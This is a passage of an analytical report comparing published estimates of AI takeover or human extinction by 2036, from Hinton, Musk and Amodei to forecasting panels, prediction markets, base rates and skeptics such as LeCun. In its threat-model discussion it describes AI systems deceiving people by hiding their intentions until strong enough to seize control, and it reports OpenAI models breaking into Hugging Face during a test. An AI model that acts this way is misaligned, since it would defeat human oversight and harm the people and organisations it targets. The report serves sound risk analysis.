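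On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned, the BBC programme Newsnight asked Hinton whether he believed there was more than a 10 percent chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. He answered that nobody knows how to estimate the chance, but that 10 percent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*.

The presenter gave Hinton a number from that week's news to judge, so his answer is weaker evidence than a figure he had worked out himself. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as echoing Anthropic's researcher, and counting the two as independent forecasts would be a mistake. Hinton did reject a much lower number, telling Newsnight that it would be silly to say 1 percent, according to the Chinese report 凤凰网科技's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026).

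Hinton's timing has changed more than his percentage. He said in the same interview that he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now thinks it could be 10 years or less. A 10 percent risk spread evenly over 30 years is about 3.5 percent per decade, so a 10 percent risk within ten years is nearly three times as high per decade. The difference is even larger if he used to place most of the risk in the later decades, as his old dates suggest. 凤凰网科技 notes that he did not explain why the period had become so much shorter.

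He is concerned mainly because people have never before created beings that may soon be smarter than themselves. He told Newsnight that such an AI could do great damage without acting in the physical world. It could cause chaos just by talking to people, and it could design biological viruses, computer viruses and cyberattacks. He said it could get rid of us in countless other ways "if it wanted to". These are reasons to think an attempt could succeed. Many of the more optimistic researchers disagree with him about a separate question, how likely AI is to want to get rid of people.

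Hinton also has reasons for not giving a higher estimate. He thinks governments will eventually cooperate because they all want to prevent AI from replacing humans, though it is an open question whether they will do so in time. According to 444's Hungarian report *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026), he told the Guardian in November 2026 that a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl might come that year or the next and finally get people's attention. His examples were a worldwide blackout caused by an AI attack and a hack that shuts down the global payment system for a week. Humanity would recover from either, and he hopes world leaders would come to their senses. In the same interview he said he does not consider himself a doomer.

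A warning of that kind would lower the risk only if it came early enough. If AI systems went from minor incidents to a successful takeover within a year or two, there might never be a survivable disaster serious enough to make governments act.

### Musk: loss of control, probably with a good ending

In July 2026 Musk told The Economist that humans would "no longer be in charge of the world in 10 years", and repeated his earlier estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of catastrophe. The two statements are consistent because he does not think losing control is itself a catastrophe. IBTimes UK reports that he considers "incredible abundance for all" the more likely result.

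Some invented arithmetic makes his position clearer. Suppose Musk is 90 percent sure that humans will lose control, and that any catastrophe would come about in that way. A 10 percent chance of catastrophe then means that about 11 percent of the futures in which AI is in charge go badly:

10% ÷ 90% ≈ 11%

If the overall chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, the chance of catastrophe once AI has taken control is about 22 percent. This would imply that Musk expects roughly eight or nine out of ten AI-run worlds to be good for people to live in. This reading is rough because he gave a ten-year timeframe for the loss of control but no end date for the catastrophe.

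Musk predicts human disempowerment by 2036. It is unclear whether he also predicts AI takeover, which this report defines as happening against human wishes. NDTV quotes him as saying that he sees no way to stop the momentum of AI and robots, and that people probably shouldn't press a stop button even if there were one. If most people agreed with him and willingly handed over control, that would not count as a takeover.

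Musk's published reasons are mostly about loss of control. He expects AI to surpass the combined intelligence of humanity in about five years. He says that if AI is further above humans than humans are above chimpanzees, it is hard to imagine humans being in charge. This is a reasonable argument that people would lose control to such an AI, but it assumes that greater intelligence brings greater power, an assumption that critics of *AI 2027* object to.

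Musk says much less about why AI would treat people well, though his whole estimate depends on it. AI and robots might produce enough for everyone, but whoever was in charge would decide whether humans received any of it. The comparison with chimpanzees isn't reassuring, because their fate now depends largely on what humans want. Musk calls it his "philosophical conclusion" to look on the bright side, which may be a good way to live but gives other people no reason to put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent rather than 60.

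### Amodei: from 25 percent to forking paths

Amodei gave his best-known estimate at an Axios event on 17 September 2025. Asked how likely AI was to end in disaster, he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent, Windows Central reports. He did not define that outcome or give a date by which it might happen. His other published estimates go as low as 10 percent.

Amodei's 25 percent estimate probably covers much more than takeover. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* describes a September 2026 essay in which he warned that humanity could lose control of advanced AI, that people could misuse it for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and that it could seriously disrupt the economy. If he had similar dangers in mind when he gave the estimate a year earlier, takeover accounts for only part of the 25 percent, and takeover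 by 2036 for less than that.

Amodei's latest statement is from September 2026, when CNN's Anderson Cooper asked him for his own probability. He said that he agrees with Coxon much more than he disagrees, but no longer gives unconditional probabilities. A 10 percent chance sounds to him like "a roll of the dice", whereas he thinks the risk depends on which path is taken. In his view, the chance of something going wrong is very low on the right paths and could be higher than 10 percent on the wrong one, according to Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?*.

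Describing the forks is useful, because it tells people what they could do to lower the risk. But it does not replace the single number, which also depends on how likely the world is to take each path. Suppose the right path carries a 2 percent risk and the wrong path 30 percent. If the world has a 70 percent chance of taking the right path, then

70% × 2% + 30% × 30% = 1.4% + 9% = 10.4%

If it has only a 30 percent chance of doing so, the total becomes 21.6 percent. With these invented values, moderate changes in how much Amodei trusts governments and competitors would move his estimate across most of his old range of 10 to 25 percent. Readers therefore most need the part he left out, which is how likely the industry is to choose well.

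NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* reports that Amodei's essay calls on the industry to slow the rate at which it makes AI more capable. According to the article, he also wants AI companies to give independent evaluators the kind of permanent access to their systems that employees have, and to agree on common safety standards and limits to the pace of development. But he told CNN that going too slowly would be dangerous, because the wrong people would then be in charge of the technology. He sees at least two ways to fail, and thinks avoiding one makes the other more likely. This is his main reason for continuing to build AI that he thinks might cause a disaster, and Coxon found he could no longer work under that reasoning.

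### Altman, Hassabis and others who give no number

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, made strong statements about AI in the same months that did not include a probability of disaster. Altman told Axios that models are becoming superhuman in many capabilities and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". NDTV reports that he says humanity is already in the singularity, which it explains as AI models being more intelligent than humans. Hassabis says humanity is in the foothills of the singularity.

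Both men supported Amodei's proposals, and Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. Their estimates could still be much lower than his, because a person can support a slowdown even at low odds. A 1 percent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and many people would accept some delay to avoid that.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was almost as vague in a lecture at Oxford in May 2026. He said AI still had a "non-zero chance" of killing everyone on the planet, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone*. Almost nobody would dispute this, because the phrase covers any probability above zero, even one in a billion.

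Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, they will permanently lose control of it, and that most people could then die, Axios reports. His statement doesn't include a percentage, but expecting loss of control implies a conditional probability of well over 50 percent. He was known for thinking that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, so the warning is a larger change for him than it would be for Yudkowsky. His estimate, like Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, has no date.

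### How the September figures changed in retelling

Several outlets combined the date in Coxon's post, which gave no probability, with the probability in Hubinger's reply, which gave a later date. Neither man had made the resulting forecast. The Irish Times, for example, reported a more than 10 percent chance that all humans would be killed by 2030 and attributed it to a "whistleblower" at Anthropic.

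"Within the next decade" is easy to misread as "by the end of the decade." If a 10 percent risk were spread evenly over the ten years from September 2026, about 4 percent would fall before the end of 2030. Treating the whole 10 percent as the risk by the end of 2030 would more than double the estimate for that period.

Other outlets got other details wrong. In *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, Chen (2026) attributes both Hubinger's number and Coxon's date to Coxon in the headline, although the summary underneath correctly attributes the number to Hubinger and applies it to the next decade. 凤凰网科技 gives the right date but names the wrong man, so Hinton appears to agree with Coxon. Briefly News' *Shut It Down* calls Hubinger a former employee, which makes it look as if he had left in protest, when he was still in charge of the work he was describing.

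Maxwell (2026) summarizes Hubinger's estimate in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, but drops the "more than" and adds that the 10 percent applies "without proper safeguards", which makes an unconditional estimate conditional. A reader who thinks companies will probably have proper safeguards would conclude that Hubinger's overall estimate is far below 10 percent, when he had said it was above.

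Musk's estimate became more extreme in a different way. The IBTimes UK article describes the event as a catastrophe or severe outcome, but its headline gives a 20 percent chance of "annihilation", and NDTV reports a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. Extinction is only one kind of catastrophe, so giving it the same percentage is a stronger claim.

### The dispute over motives

People disagree about whether the September warnings came at a good time or a very bad one for Anthropic. The company had filed confidentially in June for a stock market listing that could value it at close to $2 trillion, and OpenAI was preparing one at more than $1 trillion, Nolan reports. Critics accuse both companies of exaggerating the power of their products to raise their valuations, and of inviting regulation that would mainly benefit the firms that already dominate the market. The computer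 scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing". Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times that for some people the warnings might be partly a marketing strategy.

The charge about regulation is older. Fortune (2025) reports that in July 2025 Amodei was already quarrelling publicly with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, over Anthropic's motives. Readers of Newport disagree about whether strict rules would hurt smaller competitors. One thinks they would, because those companies would need an expensive legal department as well as expensive chips. Another replies that building such models already costs so much that regulation would add little. The first reader has a point about companies that can raise money for chips but have no experience with regulators.

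Hubinger's post is hard to explain as marketing, though, because it told the public that his employer has no plan for controlling the product it is racing to build. Hall herself later pleaded with investors not to put money into the company. According to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026), Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, so he stands to gain nothing from a higher valuation. He also says that executives and senior researchers express their fears in private but tone them down in public. Amodei's statement that "for too long the industry lied" about AI risks (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*) fits this account if he means that companies played the risks down.

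Axios spoke with dozens of people inside these AI companies over several months and found that they sounded increasingly frightened, but it concedes that outsiders cannot check such vague warnings. Forlini makes the same complaint about Coxon, who offered no documents and named no project that a regulator could stop. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of spreading fear without proof, and expects this to lead to bad policy.

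The best evidence against the marketing theory is that people without a stake in these companies give similar or higher numbers. Hinton doesn't work for an AI company, and he told the Guardian that Mark Zuckerberg, Musk and Altman understand the risks and don't care, because they want the money. Shlegeris and Jurkovic work for nonprofits, and their estimates are higher than Hubinger's. If commercial interest were the main cause of high estimates, one would expect people at the companies to give higher numbers than outsiders. Commercial interest may well influence how often executives talk about the danger, and it is a more plausible explanation for Musk's optimism, since his companies sell the AI and the robots that are supposed to bring the abundance.

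Newport also rejects the commercial explanation, but that doesn't make him trust the estimates more. He guesses that the leaders of these companies and many of their employees hold a quasi-religious belief that superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it, and that this belief leads them to act against their own market interest. If he is right, Hubinger is sincere but mistaken. Coxon's lost shares can establish sincerity, but not whether the estimate is accurate.

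Both companies will soon have to make a more careful statement in the prospectus that American law requires before a listing. A prospectus must tell investors about the risks to the business, and Nolan expects that existential risks may have to be among them. Investors can sue a company over a misleading prospectus, so its lawyers will have reason to remove both exaggeration and false reassurance, and are unlikely to include a percentage.

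## Estimates of a few percent or less from forecasting panels and platforms

Groups of forecasters give much lower numbers than most of the people discussed so far. Many of the group estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies forecasting. FRI held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022, and Rose Hadshar wrote up the results on AI with the institute. FRI also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in waves. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions, mostly about world events. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. In September 2026 FRI launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts by AI models, with the post *Automating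 Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*.

All three projects include a question about AI killing at least a tenth of humanity. None of the published figures is for 2036, so the table's 2036 figures assume an equal risk in each year from 2031 to 2050.

| Group (median) | When given | Condition | By 2030 | By 2036 (interpolated) | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | October 2022 | None | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
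| XPT AI experts | October 2022 | None | 0.35% | 1.7% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | None | 0.3% | 0.8% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 0.4% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | Rapid AI progress | 1% | 2.2% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO's AI models | September 2026 | None | 0.47% | 2.1% | 6% | 12.3% |

The interpolated figures are probably a little too high, because most of these groups seem to expect the yearly risk to grow.

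### The 2022 tournament

XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI. Participants discussed their forecasts in teams and revised them over four stages. The institute gave prizes for good written reasons.

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 any time soon, so for dates after 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and those who came closest scored highest. This rewards people for understanding other forecasters, and people who do that well may or may not be right about AI.

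The organisers asked separately about extinction, which they defined as AI reducing the world's population below 5,000. The median superforecaster gave this a 0.0001 percent chance (one in a million) by 2030 and a 0.38 percent chance by 2100. The AI experts' medians for the same dates were 0.02 percent and 3 percent. Interpolating to 2036 as before gives about 0.01 percent for the superforecasters and 0.3 percent for the AI experts. Hubinger's estimate of over 10 percent for extinction by 2036 is therefore at least 30 times the experts' figure and about a thousand times the superforecasters'.

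The superforecasters still considered AI a serious danger compared with others. They thought AI was about half as likely as nuclear weapons to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but about five times as likely to cause extinction. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the dangers, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share.

Participants with high reciprocal scores, meaning they predicted other participants' forecasts well, tended to give lower estimates. The top fifth of the AI experts on this measure, only five people, put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.24 percent, compared with 3 percent for the AI experts as a whole. This would be a reason to trust the lower estimates if people who predict their colleagues' forecasts well also predict events well. However, superforecasters scored better than experts mainly because they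 were better at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have discussed forecasts with one another a lot.

Much of the superforecasters' optimism seems to have come from doubts that AGI would arrive soon. After the tournament, 78 superforecasters answered a survey. Their median estimate for extinction by 2100 had been 0.225 percent in the tournament, but in the survey it was 1 percent on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that transforms the world just as profoundly. A single person who held both views could give AGI by 2070 at most a 22.5 percent chance, since anything higher would push their total above 0.225 percent.

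The participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI has since improved faster than many of them expected. Someone who now thinks AGI by 2070 is nearly certain, but otherwise agrees with the superforecasters, would put extinction by 2100 at about 1 percent. Expecting AGI much earlier than 2070 would probably justify a higher estimate, because it leaves more years before 2100 in which extinction could happen.

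Forecasters with good records do not always give low estimates. The Irish Times quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz on a group of nine expert forecasters who in 2023 gave a 30.5 percent chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200. The later date can explain only part of the difference from the superforecasters' estimates. When the Forecasting Research Institute moved the date from 2100 to 2200 in its question about extinction after AGI, the superforecasters' median rose from 1 to 3 percent. Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, but also that predictions differ this much because everyone is clueless. When the institute brought concerned experts and sceptics together to discuss their differences, the concerned experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent.

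### The 2026 expert panel

LEAP asked experts to consider two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The risk by 2030 is more than twelve times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, and the risk by 2050 and 2100 is roughly five times as high. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which is correct only for the two later dates.

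The experts' unconditional figures suggest how likely they consider rapid progress. If the slow and rapid scenarios were the only possibilities, and *x* were the chance of the rapid one, then for 2030

*x* × 1% + (1 − *x*) × 0.08% = 0.3%

which makes *x* about 24 percent. The figures for 2050 give 25 percent. Progress could also fall somewhere in between, so this is only a rough reading. But a reader who is convinced that AI will match the best humans by 2030 should look at the row for rapid progress.

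Even the estimate in that row is far below those from safety researchers. Jurkovic's estimate of about 50 percent for the end of 2030 is about fifty times the row's 1 percent for the same date. Part of the gap comes from different definitions of the event.

### Takeovers that would not count

LEAP counts an event as a catastrophe only if, within a five-year period, it kills more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period, which means over 800 million deaths. If AI systems seized control of every government and army but left everyone alive, the event would not count. A takeover after which the population shrank by 1 percent a year would not count either, because the population would fall by only about 5 percent in five years. An AI error in critical infrastructure that led to mass starvation on that scale would count, even if no AI took over.

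The effect of this difference in definition depends on how deadly a forecaster expects takeovers to be. Suppose half of all takeovers would kill a tenth of humanity within five years, which is roughly in line with Greenblatt's estimates. Shlegeris's 35 percent for takeover by 2036 then becomes 17.5 percent on LEAP's question, compared with the experts' interpolated figure of 0.8 percent. The definition accounts for a factor of two in a gap of more than forty, and most of the rest must be disagreement about the future. For someone like Musk, who expects AI to take charge and probably treat people well, the definition could account for nearly all of the gap.

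Estimates are much higher when the threshold for harm is lower. LEAP also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62 percent chance, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the public 35 percent. Experts and superforecasters both thought that if such an event happened, there was an even chance it would happen by 2035. Together these answers imply a roughly one in three chance of such an event by 2035.

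MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses a threshold between these two. It reports that experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as usual. But here a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or a harm to society as large as the collapse of democratic norms. MIT also reports means, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. If 78 of 80 people answer 0.0001 percent and two answer 10 percent, the median is 0.0001 percent and the mean is 0.25 percent, 2,500 times higher.

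### Metaculus and automated forecasters

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts and earn points for accuracy. Its question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) stood at 2 percent on 28 October 2025, with 142 forecasters. The five years start when AGI arrives, so this is not a ten-year estimate. Someone who agreed with the 2 percent and gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2031 would put the chance of extinction by the end of 2036 at 1 percent, counting only cases where AGI arrives that early.

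An older question, *If there is an artificial intelligence catastrophe this century* (2019), gives a better idea of what Metaculus users expect in the next ten years. It is about when such a catastrophe would happen. In a copy from February 2025, the median of 161 forecasters was June 2036, and they gave a one in four chance that it would come before August 2029. Hadshar cites a separate Metaculus forecast of 3.99 percent for an AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100. If both questions mean the same kind of catastrophe, half of that risk, or about 2 percent, falls before mid-2036. This figure is rough because it combines forecasts from different years.

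Metaculus users' and the XPT superforecasters' estimates differed by less than a factor of two for the whole century, but by nearly a factor of ten for the years to 2036. The superforecasters placed only about a tenth of the century's risk in those years.

AIRO takes the median of forecasts by four AI models, which at its launch were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. On 10 September 2026 it put the chance of an AI catastrophe within 12 months at 0.01 percent. The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 percent for Opus 5 to 7.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Under the assumption that AI would improve faster over the next six months than each model had forecast, the estimated risk by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47 to about 0.67 percent. The figures change as the institute updates the dashboard. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, gives less than 5 percent for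 2050.

The post that launched AIRO contrasts experts' low figures with a "25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades", which it attributes to Amodei. His figure had no date and was not specifically for extinction, so much of the contrast may come from comparing different events.

There is some reason to take the models seriously. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's own test in July 2026. But that test uses questions whose answers can be checked. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the economy, and that researchers still don't know how performance declines as questions become less ordinary. Human extinction is about as far from an ordinary question as possible.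 Many of the published human estimates were presumably also available to the models, so the models' estimates can't be counted as independent.

The only automated forecast for exactly ten years comes from a trial that the British newspaper The Independent ran in September 2026. The system put the chance that AI ends humanity within ten years at 0.85 percent, according to the Arabic news site Felesteen. It analysed the question from 41 angles and ran 108 searches. It described three ways the danger could grow: people misusing AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, companies reorganising work faster than workers and institutions can adapt, and human control over AI becoming a formality. Felesteen reports no separate probability for each, so it is unclear how much of the 0.85 percent comes from AI taking control. The second danger could hardly end humanity directly, but the system's analysis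 says it could lead to political unrest, which then weakens oversight of AI.

### The case for a low estimate

The forecasters' main argument is that a catastrophe within ten years needs many things to happen, and all of them soon. Someone has to build AI that is capable enough, it has to be misaligned, it has to try to take control, and it has to succeed. To count in LEAP it must then also kill a tenth of humanity, and do so before the deadline. A person who considers each of these six steps a coin toss, given the ones before, arrives at

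50% × 50% × 50% × 50% × 50% × 50% ≈ 1.6%

This result is close to the interpolated figures in the first table, and the person has not called any single step unlikely. If three of the steps are 20 percent likely instead, the result falls to 0.1 percent.

Events in the physical world also take time. Several XPT teams argued that the logistics of killing everyone would be extremely challenging. Millions of people live in remote places, and an AI would have little reason to make the great effort to find them. This is a better argument against extinction than against takeover, because an AI can control the world without reaching every village. But controlling the world requires factories, power stations and weapons, and people have to build them or let the AI build them. The LEAP experts seem to expect such delays. Even if AI matches the best humans by 2030, they place only a tenth of the century's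 risk before the end of 2030 and half of it after 2050.

Delays give people time to respond to warnings. Some LEAP forecasters expect smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity. The panel's other answers make this plausible. Experts think a disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage is about 30 times as likely by 2050 as such a catastrophe. They also give a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this would not count as such a restriction because the models were already public.

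Events in the summer of 2026 tested this argument on a small scale. A Greek version of a Bloomberg article, published by Insider.gr, reports that OpenAI revealed in late July that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. By mid-September, Altman had told staff he was open to slowing down, and Amodei had publicly called for a slowdown. So a warning with no deaths changed what company leaders said within two months. It is less clear whether it will change what the companies do for long, because competition between them is as strong as before.

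XPT participants who gave higher estimates had replies to most of these arguments. They argued that people would have to stop every takeover attempt, because one success would be enough. They expected people to put AI in charge of critical systems because doing so would be much more efficient, so AI could take over with much less physical work. They also thought an AI might improve itself so quickly that people would have little time to react. The argument that smaller disasters would warn people is weakest for an AI that hides its intentions until it can win, because such an AI might never cause one. It is much stronger for an AI that makes visible mistakes before then.

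### How the choice of base rate moves the number

Good forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before, and then adjust it for what is special about the case. Superhuman AI has never existed, so forecasters first have to decide what counts as similar. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff collected possible reference classes, which are groups of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might belong to. The table shows the chance of human extinction within ten years of that arrival, based on several of these classes.

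| Reference class | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Known threats, such as asteroids, supernovas and bioterrorism | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | 1.6% | 16.5% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and drugs | 2.3% | 58.5% |
| Earlier inventions that looked dangerous | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The averages differ by a factor of more than 3,000. The product figures are a poor guide to extinction, because most defects that lead to a recall kill nobody. Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the arrival of intelligent species and the second most to the known threats.

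Even after choosing a reference class, a forecaster can get very different starting figures from the same fact, depending on which species are counted. About half of all large animal species died out after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant example, the starting figure for the chance of extinction over a superior species' whole lifetime is 50 percent. Averaging over all eight great ape species lowers it to about 6 percent, because Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Averaging over the roughly 450 primate species gives 0.1 percent.

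Inventions raise a similar problem. None has ever wiped out humanity, but a record of zero disasters does not prove that the risk is zero. Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical rule which, after *n* inventions without an extinction, estimates the risk from the next one as

0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1)

Sorting all threatening inventions into seven broad categories gives an estimate of about 6 percent, while counting 80 separate inventions gives about 0.6 percent. The estimate also depends heavily on the starting assumption behind the rule, because the data contain no extinctions to correct it. They could not contain any, since no one would survive to record one.

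Even the method of averaging can change the estimate more than a hundredfold. Freitas-Groff's ordinary weighted average across the classes is about 1 percent for ten years, and the geometric average is about 0.007 percent. The geometric average is lower because it gives very small values much more influence. For example, the ordinary average of 10 percent and 0.001 percent is about 5 percent, but their geometric average is 0.1 percent.

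Freitas-Groff also looked at control, which is closer to takeover than extinction is. The average here is much higher, about 14 percent for the first ten years, but it measures the share of humanity's resources that superhuman AI would control, not the probability of takeover. A 14 percent share could mean a 14 percent chance that AI controls everything, or near certainty that it runs a seventh of the economy while people run the rest. The figures also vary widely by reference class, from 1.5 percent for intelligent species to 20 percent for governments and companies and 26 percent for AI's projected share of the economy. Still, the base rates are less reassuring about control than about extinction, and the panels asked mainly about deaths.

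All these figures are for a period that starts when superhuman AI arrives, so an estimate for 2036 should be lower, depending on how soon a person expects that to happen.

Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and presents the numbers as a place to start. One objection is that each side can pick the reference class that suits it. He replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. Starting at 0.001 percent means comparing AI to an asteroid, which does not plan or adapt, while starting at 50 percent means comparing it to a second human species and ignoring that people get to design AI.

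### Paying people who correctly predict extinction

Forecasters usually earn trust by having their predictions checked. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied expert forecasts, dealt with vague predictions by tying each one to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting for the result. Harford points out that this method does not work well for predictions of human extinction.

Prediction markets that use money have the same problem. Consider a contract that pays $1 if AI has killed everyone ten years from now. A buyer who is right cannot collect, so the contract is worth nothing to anyone who plans to keep it, however likely extinction is. Sellers, however, have little reason to push the price down to zero. Someone who sells at 2 cents must deposit the other 98 cents for ten years to gain 2 cents, a return of about 0.2 percent a year. If they can earn 5 percent a year elsewhere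 and the market pays no interest on deposits, they should sell only above 39 cents, even if they are certain that humanity will survive. A price between 0 and 39 cents is therefore poor evidence of the risk. Some traders may also buy in the hope of reselling after frightening news, in which case the price follows public mood.

Points on Metaculus and play money on the prediction market Manifold do not give people a reason to forecast extinction honestly, because an answer of 0 percent gets the best score in every future where anyone survives to be scored. People may still answer honestly because they care about the question. Contracts on takeover without extinction would be a little better, since there would be survivors, but a winner could collect only if the AIs in charge let the market pay out and money still had value.

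The bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky avoids the problem that a pessimist who wins may not be alive to collect. Caplan, the optimist, paid first, so Yudkowsky already has the money.

In principle, such terms could reveal a probability if one knew how the pessimist values money over time. Take the earlier example of $100 now against $200 in twelve years. Suppose that, if survival were certain, he would value $100 now as much as $140 then. The bet is worthwhile only if his expected repayment is below $140:

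(1 − *p*) × $200 < $140

So he should accept the bet only if he puts *p*, the chance that the world ends first, above 30 percent. That threshold applies only if he cannot borrow more cheaply. If a bank offered him $100 now for $150 in twelve years, he should take the loan instead of the bet, however pessimistic he was, because he wouldn't have to repay the bank if the world ended, either.

Bets of this kind also could hardly distinguish a 2 percent estimate from a 0.01 percent one, though they might distinguish someone who expects disaster from someone who does not. A 2 percent chance of extinction raises the fair repayment from $140 to about $143, and that $3 increase is less than the difference between many banks' interest rates. The bet also leaves out takeovers that people survive, since Yudkowsky has to pay if humans are still living on the Earth's surface, whoever is in charge.

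AIRO, by contrast, includes smaller harms, such as AI-related incidents that cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion of damage. Those forecasts can be checked because humanity would survive such incidents, and Harford thinks the smaller losses might help us understand the larger risks. This evidence should be most useful for catastrophes that grow out of ordinary accidents and attacks, and least useful for a takeover by an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to win.

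## Why some AI researchers put the chance near zero

Yann LeCun is the best-known AI researcher who considers a takeover almost impossible. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He was Meta's chief AI scientist and now chairs his own company, AMI Labs. Unlike most people who agree with him, he has given a numerical estimate.

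| Person | Number | Period the claim covers | Factor it mainly lowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Below 0.01% (April 2024) | None stated | All three |
| Michael I. Jordan, machine learning researcher | None, dismissive (October 2026) | None stated | Capable AI in time |
| Andrew Ng, machine learning researcher | None, dismissive (2015) | None stated | Capable AI in time |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | Offered a bet on AGI, not on takeover (2022) | To the end of 2029 | Capable AI in time |
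| Michael Vermeer, security researcher | None, extinction "cannot be ruled out" (2025) | None stated | Success |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists | Chose not to give one (2025) | The foreseeable future | Success |

### LeCun's number

LeCun explained his figure of 0.01 percent by saying that AI is less likely to wipe us out than an asteroid. An asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hits Earth roughly once in 100 million years, or about a one in ten million chance per decade. That is a thousand times lower than 0.01 percent, so his comparison implies a much smaller risk than his figure does.

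Axios later quoted LeCun making a weaker claim. He said that any estimate is a wild guess, but that p(doom) is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Someone who gives nuclear war a 1 percent chance per decade could agree and still put p(doom) at 0.1 percent, ten times LeCun's 2024 figure.

To get to 0.01 percent by 2036, a person has to think all three steps to a takeover are improbable, for example

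5% × 5% × 4% = 0.01%

or be 99.99 percent sure that one of them will not happen. This is hard to combine with the view that every guess is wild. If LeCun allowed a 1 percent chance that his reasoning is mistaken and the risk is really 10 percent, that alone would contribute 0.1 percent.

This year's events have not changed Yann LeCun's mind. He isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). On 22 November he accused Dario Amodei of hyping the dangers to keep control of the technology, according to NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026).

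LeCun's colleagues Bengio and Hinton have moved away from his view. In a 2023 exchange reproduced in *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, LeCun said he thought neither of them believed that AI would kill everyone "with any significant probability". That July, Bengio put the chance of a catastrophe at about 20 percent, and Hinton now considers 10 percent within a decade a reasonable estimate.

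### Language models as a dead end

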